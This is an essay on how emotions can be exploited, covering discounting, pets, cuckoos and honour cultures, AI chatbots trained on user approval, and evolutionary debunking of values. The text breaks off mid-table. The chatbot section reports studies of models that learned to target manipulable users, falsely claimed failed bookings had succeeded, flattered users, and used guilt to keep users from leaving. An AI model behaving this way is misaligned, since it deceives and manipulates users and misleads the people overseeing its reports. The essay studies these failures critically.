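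Ainslie (2006), in *Emotion*, describes how a trader can buy a good from someone who currently undervalues it, wait until she overvalues it, and sell it back at a profit. Ainslie's main explanation for such swings is the way people discount rewards that lie in the future. Many experiments suggest that the value of a reward rises steeply just before it arrives. A simple formula with this property is

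value = amount ÷ (1 + days of delay)

A person can choose either 60 in ten days or 100 in twelve days, and she values each reward by dividing it by one plus the delay in days. Today the 60 is worth 60 ÷ 11, or about 5.5, and the 100 is worth 100 ÷ 13, or about 7.7, so she prefers the 100. On the tenth day the 60 is worth 60 and the 100 only about 33, so she prefers the 60. If she started with a ticket for the 60, a trader could charge her a small fee today to exchange it for a ticket for the 100, and another fee on the tenth day to change it back. Exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, never produces such a reversal.

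The trader doesn't have to lie about the watch or threaten to destroy it. The woman would rather have the watch and the 300 than the watch alone, both when she sells it and when she buys it back, and she could have kept the watch and the money by doing nothing. No single ranking of the watch against money can explain the two trades. Each trade is reasonable when she makes it if the watch is worth 400 to her in one mood and 700 in another, but her preferences still conflict over the two weeks. Forgery and leverage don't reveal this kind of inconsistency.

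One round of trading is weak evidence even of that. She may have failed to foresee how much she would miss the watch, as the subway passengers failed to foresee their regret. By the fourth sale she has had several chances to learn, so ignorance is a weaker explanation. The cycle also doesn't show which price reflects what she really wants. She may undervalue the watch on calm days because she is too detached, or overvalue it when she longs for it.

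People can protect themselves by limiting their own future choices. Someone tempted to sell a family watch could give it to a sister and ask her not to return it for sale, or adopt a rule against selling anything that belonged to the family. Ainslie argues that such rules work because a person who breaks one today expects to break it again, and so has more to lose than one watch. He thinks people come closest to discounting the future consistently in competitive markets where others could otherwise exploit their inconsistency to take their money repeatedly. Outside such markets, a trader can profit by selling people temptations and then selling them ways to resist.

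### Whether pets exploit their owners

*Why do people love their pets?* (Archer, 1997) argues that pets manipulate human responses that evolved for relationships with other people, mainly between parents and children. The dog's owner still doesn't fit neatly into any of the earlier cases, because nobody has deceived her about what a dog is and she doesn't keep selling it and buying it back.

In a shorter article from the same year, *Reigning cats and dogs*, Archer classes pets as social parasites, animals that benefit from a relationship at the other party's expense. Archer compares them to a beetle that lives in ant colonies. Ants recognise one another through a few signals of touch and smell, and the beetle imitates these, so the ants take care of it. Archer thinks pets trigger human parental care in a similar though less extreme way. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that people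 respond parentally to large foreheads, big eyes and chubby cheeks, which the young of many species share. Popular breeds of family dog keep features of young wolves.

Baby-like features only start the relationship. Dogs and cats also show affection, play with objects and have recognisable moods, and most owners in one American survey talked to their pets. Some owners told vets that they would rather lose their spouse than their pet. Archer's explanation is that owners may get more satisfaction from pets than from human company because pets, especially dogs, seem not to judge people.

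This last point makes it hard to call the relationship exploitation, if exploitation means gaining at someone's expense. Suppose a dog costs 1,500 a year and its company is worth 2,500 to its owner. She gains 1,000 a year by her own valuation. Archer's charge of parasitism concerns only her reproductive fitness, which falls if she would otherwise have spent the money on a grandchild.

Archer infers that pets reduce their owners' fitness from what the money, time and affection given to the animals could have achieved elsewhere. Showing this directly would require comparing how many children owners and other people have, which is the same evidence Archer says is needed to show that pets increase fitness. The anthrozoologist Bradshaw, interviewed for the Sun Journal's *Why do we love pets?* (2018), rejects the idea that pets make people live longer but accepts that contact with a well-behaved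 pet reduces stress. Bradshaw also regards pet-keeping as an intrinsic part of human nature with deep evolutionary roots.

A couple who adopt an unrelated baby feel and act much as biological parents do, though spending the money on a niece might have done more for their own fitness. On Archer's reasoning, the baby also benefits from responses that evolved to help kin. Yet few people would say that the baby exploits its parents or that their love is a mistake. The parents know it is not their genetic child, and its crying accurately signals that it needs care.

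The old dog's whimper is also an accurate signal, because the dog is in pain. The fraudster's hospital bill is false, and the cuckoo's call signals a brood that doesn't exist. An emotion can therefore serve something other than its evolved function without anyone being exploited. The history of parental feeling doesn't settle how much we should do for a dog or a child, though many other differences between them might matter. Whether a misfired emotion can be a real value is a separate question.

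### Values learned from other people

In Archer's account, pets evoke feelings that evolved for children. But people also learn what to feel strongly about. According to National Geographic, the psychologist Harold Herzog attributes the love of pets to an innate readiness to form attachments combined with rapid cultural change.

Sripada and Stich (2004) argue in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions* that this kind of learning can make emotions harm the person who has them. Many emotions depend on what they call a value structure, the set of goals, norms and values that a person holds. Anger at a demeaning offence, for example, requires some idea of what counts as demeaning. People get these values from their genes, their own experience and other people, and each source can supply values that lower fitness.

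Their main example of an outdated cultural value is honour. Herders whose animals were easy to steal and who had no police protection benefited from a reputation for answering insults with violence. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that such herders brought this code to the American South, where it outlasted herding. Nisbett and Cohen had a large man bump into white male students at the University of Michigan and insult them. Observers rated most southerners as more angry than amused, and most northerners as the reverse. In a second experiment, levels of cortisol and testosterone, hormones linked to stress and aggression, rose much more in the southerners.

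Sripada and Stich call an emotion irrational if it lowers fitness in present conditions. By that standard, a southerner's anger may be irrational even if he sincerely wants to defend his honour. Later work by Cohen and colleagues suggests that he is also making a mistake he would recognise himself. Southerners no longer thought less of a man who ignored an insult, but they believed that other people would, so they made sacrifices to keep up a reputation that most people no longer cared about.

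Food taboos are harder to correct with facts. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon refuse to eat snake, a plentiful source of protein, even when they know it is not poisonous. Sripada and Stich think such taboos often begin when someone falls ill after a meal and others copy the aversion, first from prestigious people and then because it has become common. Copying successful people is usually sensible, since it is hard to tell which of their habits made them successful, but it leads people to copy useless or harmful habits along with the good ones.

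Advertisers can exploit people's tendency to copy those with high status. Sripada and Stich mention mothers in poor countries who quickly took up formula feeding, which was bad for their babies, partly because advertisements suggested that high-status people fed their own children that way. The mothers presumably still wanted healthy babies, so the advertisements misled them about how to feed them, and accurate information could have helped. Someone who feels disgust at snake meat has no comparable mistake to correct, because other people have shaped the value itself, perhaps without anyone gaining from it.

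### Good on average, with defences

Defenders of the evolutionary view can accept nearly all of this. A mechanism that others can exploit may still have served our ancestors better than any alternative available to them. Rats and people can develop a strong aversion to a food after getting sick once, even if the sickness comes hours after the meal. About 30% of Americans report such an aversion, and many of these foods are harmless. Sripada and Stich agree that the mechanism was presumably useful in ancestral conditions, because giving up one safe food does much less harm than eating poison twice.

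Defenders also reply that exploitation creates selection for defences. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that hosts are better at rejecting foreign eggs when the cuckoos or other brood parasites that target them lay more convincing eggs. It also finds that birds that have rejected unusual eggs become more likely to reject later ones. Kilner and Naomi Langmore discovered that some Australian hosts reject cuckoo chicks as well. Reed warblers don't, and Kilner still couldn't say exactly why.

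A forged cue can also fail. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recordings of cuckoo chicks at the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. Males brought less food than they did in silence or when they heard swallow chicks, although the researchers had expected the calls to increase feeding. Females also brought less, but only in response to cuckoos that warblers had raised. The researchers had only one recording of a cuckoo that swallows had raised, so that comparison is weak. Still, the result suggests that cuckoos' calls suit the hosts they usually exploit and don't work on every parent.

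Defences have costs of their own. *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* notes that a bird may throw out its own eggs by mistake or damage them while removing a foreign one. At Tian and colleagues' site, cuckoos had laid in 62 of 373 nests of the Oriental reed warbler, or 16.6%. Suppose a suspicious bird always saves its brood from a cuckoo but destroys its brood by mistake in a share m of the nests without one. Suspicion is worthwhile if

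0.166 > 0.834 × m

that is, if m is below about 20%. If cuckoos laid in only 1% of nests, m would have to be below about 1%. Where parasites are rare, a bird that accepts everything may therefore leave more descendants than one that checks, even though any cuckoo that arrives will fool it.

These replies explain why exploitable emotions exist, but those emotions may not suit present conditions. "Good on average" means good across the mixture of honest and false cues that our ancestors met. Fraudsters can change a script in an afternoon, much faster than selection can adjust emotions to a new mixture. Investigators in the UK report growing use of AI-generated images and messages in romance fraud, and a chatbot that people become attached to could adapt its cues to each user.

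People can learn rules to protect themselves, without waiting for natural selection to produce a defence. The City of London Police advise the public never to send money to someone they haven't met face to face. Following this rule doesn't require judging whether a distant lover is sincere, so it protects even people who are completely convinced by a fake one. But it also stops them from helping a sincere lover who really is ill, much as a suspicious warbler sometimes throws out its own egg.

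## What happens when software learns to win emotional approval

Software can end up making emotional appeals like those a romance fraudster makes on purpose, without anyone choosing them. This can happen if its makers train it on signs that people like it, such as a thumbs-up, a long conversation or a renewed subscription. This kind of reinforcement learning scores a language model's replies for approval and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score doesn't record why someone liked a reply, so flattery is rewarded as much as good advice if it earns as many thumbs-up. A company can get a similar result without further training if it tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that people use for longer, much as natural selection kept the cuckoo calls that brought more food.

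Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use the term "social reward hacking" for cases where a system's social cues win it approval or attention at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Showing that this has happened requires evidence both that the cues won approval or attention and that they left the user worse off. Most studies measure approval and attention much better than they measure harm to the user.

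### Learning from a thumbs-up

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users like it to encourage them in something harmful. Of these users, 90% give a thumbs-up to an encouraging reply and 30% to a sensible one. Among all other users, the figures are 20% and 80%. If everyone receives the sensible reply, 79% approve. If everyone receives the encouraging one, about 21% do. But if the model can recognise the 2% and give each group the reply it prefers, approval rises to 80.2%. The gain is only 1.2 percentage points, but training still favours it because the score includes no penalty for encouraging harm.

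Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models can learn to target people who are easy to manipulate. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users discussed their problems with a chatbot therapist, and 2% of them had descriptions hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users in habits such as drug abuse and gave the others appropriate advice. In another setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

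The obvious remedies worked only partly. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying but began steering users away from booking at all. Adding ordinary safety training made little difference to the therapist's behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find such users if they exist, but not how common they are.

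On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

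Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on their approval and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither statement reports how the update affected its users, so the episode is better evidence about which behaviour wins approval than about whether that behaviour does harm.

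Later research compared approval with other outcomes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that people using Anthropic's model Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations that might weaken their own judgement. In a live experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering replies about a conflict 0.38 points higher in quality than other replies and were more inclined to come back. Their certainty that they were in the right also rose by about one point, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by half a point. A person who was in the right might endorse that change later, but someone who lost a friend over a quarrel that was her own fault probably would not, even though she would have given the reply the same high rating.

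### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and their makers usually earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages and then said it was leaving.

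In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to farewells used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, made by a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, never did so. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but no human users took part in the audit. We also can't tell from the audit whether the tactics came from engagement data, designers' instructions or romantic fiction the models had learned from.

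The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye message. They received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or keep talking. In another, 1,137 people read the same kinds of exchange and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
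| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The plea is a forged cue because it signals a need that the app gives no sign of having. It kept people on the app for less time than the other tactics did, and it put many of them off. The hint worked best. People recognised it as manipulative, but it did not make them keener to stop using the app. In a further experiment, the hint made people more curious but did not make them expect more enjoyment from continuing.

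That looks like influence without benefit, but the loss was only about 80 seconds, and some participants may have been happy to stay, since the researchers had told everyone to say goodbye. What people wrote after a manipulative reply is stronger evidence. In a sample of those who kept talking, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as they might with a person whose feelings they didn't want to hurt.

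US states have begun to restrict such tactics, mainly to protect children. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Common requirements include telling users that they are talking to an AI and having a procedure for users in crisis. On 10 September, California added a stricter law that requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). On 28 October, New York banned twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. From 1 January 2027, the state attorney general will be able to sue developers who break the law, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot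 behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The banned features include simulated emotions and flattery, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), and the sponsor's memo mentions chatbots that simulate sadness when a child stops using them. The New York law still allows chatbots to send the replies in the table to adults who have proved their age.

### Whether chatbots make people less lonely

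*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), also led by De Freitas, found a benefit. In its last experiment, people who had just talked to a companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 in a control group, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. People who feel less lonely have got something they wanted, even if the companion feels nothing. But the researchers measured loneliness straight after the conversation, when relief should be greatest, so this result doesn't show whether a companion would still help after a year.

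*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. The 981 people who finished, out of 2,539 recruited, became slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, the season or something else in participants' lives could explain both changes.

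In a month-long study, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations.

The random assignment provides stronger evidence, but the results are mixed. People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than those who chose their own, but they were less dependent on the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot for equally long, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the engaging voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and comparing people with equal usage leaves out any harm from the extra time.

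Averages could also hide large effects on a few people. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. For most of about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, the software rarely or never detected any given cue. In the top tenth, such cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Yet only a minority of the 4,076 survey respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, even among heavy users.

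A larger trial varied how much the software behaved like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it warmer or cooler. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the cool ones were formal and distant. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

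At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people felt less understood by the chatbot, especially if it was warm, but grew sadder when their conversations ended. The warm versions made people no healthier emotionally or socially than the cool ones did. A company that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later.

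Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. On average, though, people still liked the warm versions more at the end. Their sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something they enjoy without being dependent on it. The results for individuals are more worrying, because for every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cool one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

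Another trial suggests that companion chatbots are not unusually habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with a companion every day for three weeks with people who played word games such as Wordle. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later of what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants, found that the games had been more habit-forming.

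Few of these trials had a group that gave up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey. The longer block had no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

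The participants knew which group they were in. All of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed the people most attached to it. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some people in the two-week group turned to friends or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. Software can apparently make people a little lonelier just by being useful, without any emotional appeal. Heavy and light users gained about the same from stopping, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use itself causes loneliness.

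### Losing GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who called the old model a friend and "cried all morning". After protests, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It then announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

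That percentage is a poor measure of how attached people were. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the model had come back only for subscribers, so most people could not have chosen it. A thousandth of ChatGPT's users would also be 500,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of those who minded most tried to build their own versions.

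*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of a personal bond with the model in 402 (27%). Other users had spent months learning to get good work out of it and complained, as they might about any discontinued tool, that OpenAI had removed it without warning.

Even where users had bonded with a model, their grief at losing it isn't evidence that they were exploited. People also grieve for their dogs, which were bred partly for traits that people found appealing, so selection for human approval can produce something people are glad to have. But a company can withdraw a model and then return it to paying customers, which nobody can do with someone's dog. That control gives the company leverage over customers who love the model, whether or not it means to use it. GPT-4o also had a reputation for telling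 people what they wanted to hear. Its users' grief doesn't show whether they would have valued it as much had they known how training on approval produces such replies.

### What a user would endorse

Developers typically treat a person's goals as fixed and ask whether an AI system serves them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't suit AI companions, because a companion that someone talks to every day can change what she wants and how she judges the companion. Under what they call socioaffective alignment, developers would account for this influence over time. They would also have to address three conflicts within a person: between what she wants now and what is good for her later, between choosing for herself and letting the system shape her choices, and between the company of AI and the company of people.

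Their suggested safeguard is to help users notice patterns they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". But the companion may also have shaped how users reflect. A woman who says after a year that she is glad to have her artificial boyfriend may be right about her own life, or she may have stopped wanting what she gave up for him. Overruling her is also risky, since people are entitled to comforts that researchers wouldn't choose. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it was also planning a version of ChatGPT for over-18s on the principle of "treating adults like adults".

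Researchers could improve on counting thumbs-up by telling people about a tactic and letting them switch it off. The extra 80 seconds would look like exploitation if most users of a companion app turned off the hint that it has one more thing to say, and more like the effect of a television cliffhanger if they left it on. De Freitas and colleagues did not offer users that choice.

They could also ask people again after a break, when the companion has had less chance to influence the answer. Zhao and colleagues' study came close to this test. Two weeks after the block ended, participants who had gone without AI for longer reported using it less than the others did, which suggests they may have liked the change. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was too small to distinguish from chance.

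Neither test shows what a person would have done instead. Suppose an evening with a chatbot is worth 5 to a lonely man, an evening with friends is worth 8, and an evening alone is worth 2. If he would otherwise have seen friends one evening in four, his evenings would have averaged 3.5, so the chatbot makes him better off. If he would have seen them three evenings in four, his evenings would have averaged 6.5, so the chatbot makes him worse off. He enjoys the conversations equally in both cases and rates them the same.

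## Whether the evolutionary origin of an emotion bears on what we should value

The lonely man's ratings show that he enjoys talking to the chatbot, but not whether it is good for him. Burnham and Phelan argue in *Biological welfare economics* (2023) that every report of happiness has this weakness, because natural selection did not shape happiness to benefit the person who feels it. If so, the dog's owner may have a reason to doubt her valuation of 5,000 once she learns that her feelings for the dog probably evolved for the care of children. Some writers think the history of those feelings makes no difference, while others want to use it to define what humans value. Some philosophers would tell her to base her valuation on the dog itself rather than on how her feelings evolved.

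### Happiness as an incentive

Welfare economists judge a society by how well off its people are by their own standards. If a clinic could guarantee the dog's recovery for 3,000 and the owner would have paid 5,000, they would call the 2,000 difference her consumer surplus. They add up such surpluses to compare policies.

Burnham and Phelan think these sums are a poor measure of welfare. In their view, selection shaped human emotions solely to make people behave in ways that left them more descendants than their rivals. They quote women who describe pain in childbirth so intense that they wanted to die, and users of drugs such as heroin who describe a bliss that took away all their troubles. Yet hardly anyone would advise people to take heroin instead of having children.

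An economist could answer that labour pain is worth enduring for a happier life as a parent. Burnham and Phelan reply that there is no evidence that parents are happier than people without children. This is a good reason not to equate a person's welfare with her happiness, but a weaker reason to distrust what she wants. A woman who knows that labour will hurt, and that she may be no happier afterwards, may want a child more than she wants to be happy.

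Heroin is a harder case for economists because its users do choose it. Burnham and Phelan imagine that the world forgets how to make fentanyl, a similar drug, and they think even addicts would be better off without the thing that gives them the most pleasure. But many addicts already wish they could stop, and it is clear without evolutionary theory that the drug is ruining them. The theory is more useful for predicting that pleasure will also mislead people wherever something new produces it without the benefits that once came with it.

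Envy creates a different problem. Burnham and Phelan retell a folk tale in which a god offers a farmer any wish but will give each of his neighbours twice as much. The farmer asks to lose an eye, so that his neighbours will lose both of theirs. If people care this much about their relative position, giving half a population extra food and cars without taking anything from the rest will still make many of the rest less happy. An economist who takes all feelings at face value has to count that unhappiness as a loss, even if we disapprove of the envy behind it.

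Burnham and Phelan don't propose fitness as a better standard. They say that biology has no replacement to offer, and they warn against the naturalistic fallacy, which for them includes judging how good something is by its history. That warning limits their own argument, because it means a pleasure's history can't show that the pleasure is good or bad. The history can only take away a reason to trust happiness, since someone who assumed that it existed to guide her towards her own good now knows that it didn't evolve for that.

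Their choice of examples also reflects ordinary values. They classify modern habits by their effect on survival and reproduction, and they list colonoscopies among the good ones. But people have a colonoscopy at 60 because they want to go on living, even though it will do little to increase the number of their descendants.

Burnham and Phelan still use consumer surplus for one purpose, predicting how hard people will resist a policy. Rhino horn can sell for more than $100,000 a kilogram, so protecting rhinos will be expensive. Similarly, the owner's 5,000 indicates how hard she would fight a ban on costly surgery for old dogs. They don't think it settles whether the ban would make her worse off.

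### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street asks whether evolution casts doubt on value judgements in general. The target of Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, is realism, the view that some truths about what is good, or about what we have reason to do, hold independently of all our attitudes. A realist might hold that parents should care for their children, and that this would be true even if every human being, after careful thought, disagreed. The argument has five steps:

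1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must either deny or accept that this influence is related to the independent truths about value.
3. If there is no relation, most of our value judgements are probably wrong.
4. If there is a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
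5. Realism therefore leads either to an implausible scepticism or to bad science, so we should reject it.

For the first step, Street points to judgements that are common across cultures, such as the judgements that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should repay kindness. People could in principle have believed that they had reason to scream at purple things, but nobody does. Street thinks selection shaped our judgements indirectly, by giving us cruder tendencies, which we share with chimpanzees, to feel that a situation calls for some response. Those tendencies influence the judgements we later put into words. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's infants, and human ethics would look very different.

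In the third step, Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and so could arrive only by luck. She argues that careful reflection would not correct the course, because we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, and selection has influenced those too.

We can also put this worry in terms of probability. Holding a belief is evidence for it only if we would have been less likely to hold it had it been false:

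odds after = odds before × P(belief if true) ÷ P(belief if false)

Suppose there is a 0.95 probability that selection would have given us the belief that parents should care for their children, whether or not the belief is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so our holding the belief is not evidence for or against its truth. A realist can object to comparing the two cases, because many realists think that basic moral truths, like those of arithmetic, could not have been otherwise. It is then unclear what it means to assign a probability to our holding the belief if it were false.

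For the fourth step, Street compares two explanations of why people feel that they should look after their children. One is that the feeling is a perception of a truth and that perceiving such truths helped our ancestors. The other is that parents with the feeling looked after their children, so more of the children survived. The second is simpler, because it works whether or not there are any independent truths about value. It also avoids having to explain how perceiving such a truth would help anyone, since a truth about value can't injure a person the way an unseen fire can.

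Street's simpler explanation also accounts for our mistakes. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and selection could easily have favoured this. A realist who thinks the tendency is wrong can't explain it as a perception of the truth.

Realists have defended both options. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the idea that selection tracks moral truths is more plausible than most people think, because the three main objections to it fail. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) considers the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, selection has led us to many correct judgements by making us value what we enjoy and avoid what hurts, without our having to perceive value. If it is false, many of our judgements are wrong and a realist should accept scepticism. Either way,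 evolution gives realists no new reason to worry. But this argument gives no reason to think that pleasure really is good.

Street also argues that the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. After certain drugs or operations, some patients say that they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If a drug made a man enjoy the sensation of his broken leg, he should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but Street finds it implausible that the sensation itself would give him a reason to stop it. If we say that a sensation he enjoys isn't pain, then pain is bad because the person having it minds it. A realist could accept this and still hold that it is bad for any creature to have a sensation it minds, whatever anyone thinks about the matter.

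Street does not conclude from this that people should give up their values. On the antirealist view that Street prefers, truths about value depend on which of our attitudes, whatever their origin, survive when we examine each in light of the others. The dog's owner can still be wrong on this view, for example if spending the money on surgery conflicts with a promise to help her grandson and the promise matters more to her. But she isn't wrong merely because her love has an evolutionary explanation, since the values she would use to criticise it have one too.

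### Keeping the values that selection left us

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, reached a similar conclusion in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who wants humans to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, and asks why she didn't make them care only about that. People with only that goal would never use contraception. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a burden, and then kill herself.

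In the economists' models, such people are absent because of limits on what our ancestors could know. Yudkowsky's explanation also depends on the order in which mental abilities evolved. For millions of years, animals learned from rewards, such as the taste of fat, that had usually accompanied reproductive success. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they used the new ability to get the rewards they already wanted. An engineer might have replaced all those rewards with the single goal of spreading one's genes, but natural selection can't redesign a working brain from scratch. Humans were left with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including tastes for music, novelty and learning for its own sake.

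A life devoted to spreading one's genes looks dreary by those tastes. Yudkowsky admits that evolution produced the tastes too, and answers "So what?" *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests the reader's own view by asking whether they would agree to die now if something else then used their atoms to spread their genes as widely as possible. This would be an excellent offer if fitness were what people wanted. The writer would refuse it, but would accept if the replacement pursued everything the writer would want after full reflection.

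The offer shows that people don't value fitness above all else. It is less useful for deciding what to do when the shards conflict, as when the owner loves both her dog and her grandson. It also doesn't imply that people should ignore what they learn about their ancestry. Someone who discovers that her distrust of foreigners is probably left over from life in small, hostile groups may decide to resist it. She needs another value, such as fairness, to do so, but the discovery could prompt her to ask whether the distrust is justified.

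### Using evolution to define human values

Researchers who hope to build AI systems that learn human values need to decide what those systems should look for. Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, reasoned faster and were closer to their own ideals, and then act on the desires that converged. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley objects that nobody knows whether this process would reach an answer, or whether there would be only one.

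Dearnaley proposes defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. Some concern a person's own life, such as liking flowers, parks and temperatures of about 75°F (24°C). Others, such as a sense of fairness, help people live in groups. A person may want all the money in the bank, but humans also evolved to accept that most of it isn't theirs. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala suggests an alternative definition based on how the brain represents what is worth pursuing. Under this definition, a value's present role matters more than its evolutionary origin.

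According to Dearnaley, shared moral intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, meaning they rank some pairs and leave others unranked. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks them all. A utility function U fits the intuitions if U(x) is greater than U(y) whenever the intuitions rank x above y.

Suppose nearly everyone agrees that it is better for the dog to recover than to die, and better for the owner's grandson to receive 3,000 than nothing, but people disagree about which matters more. Here are three possible utility functions:

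| Outcome | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog recovers, grandson gets 3,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dog recovers, grandson gets nothing | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dog dies, grandson gets 3,000 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Dog dies, grandson gets nothing | 0 | 0 | 7 |

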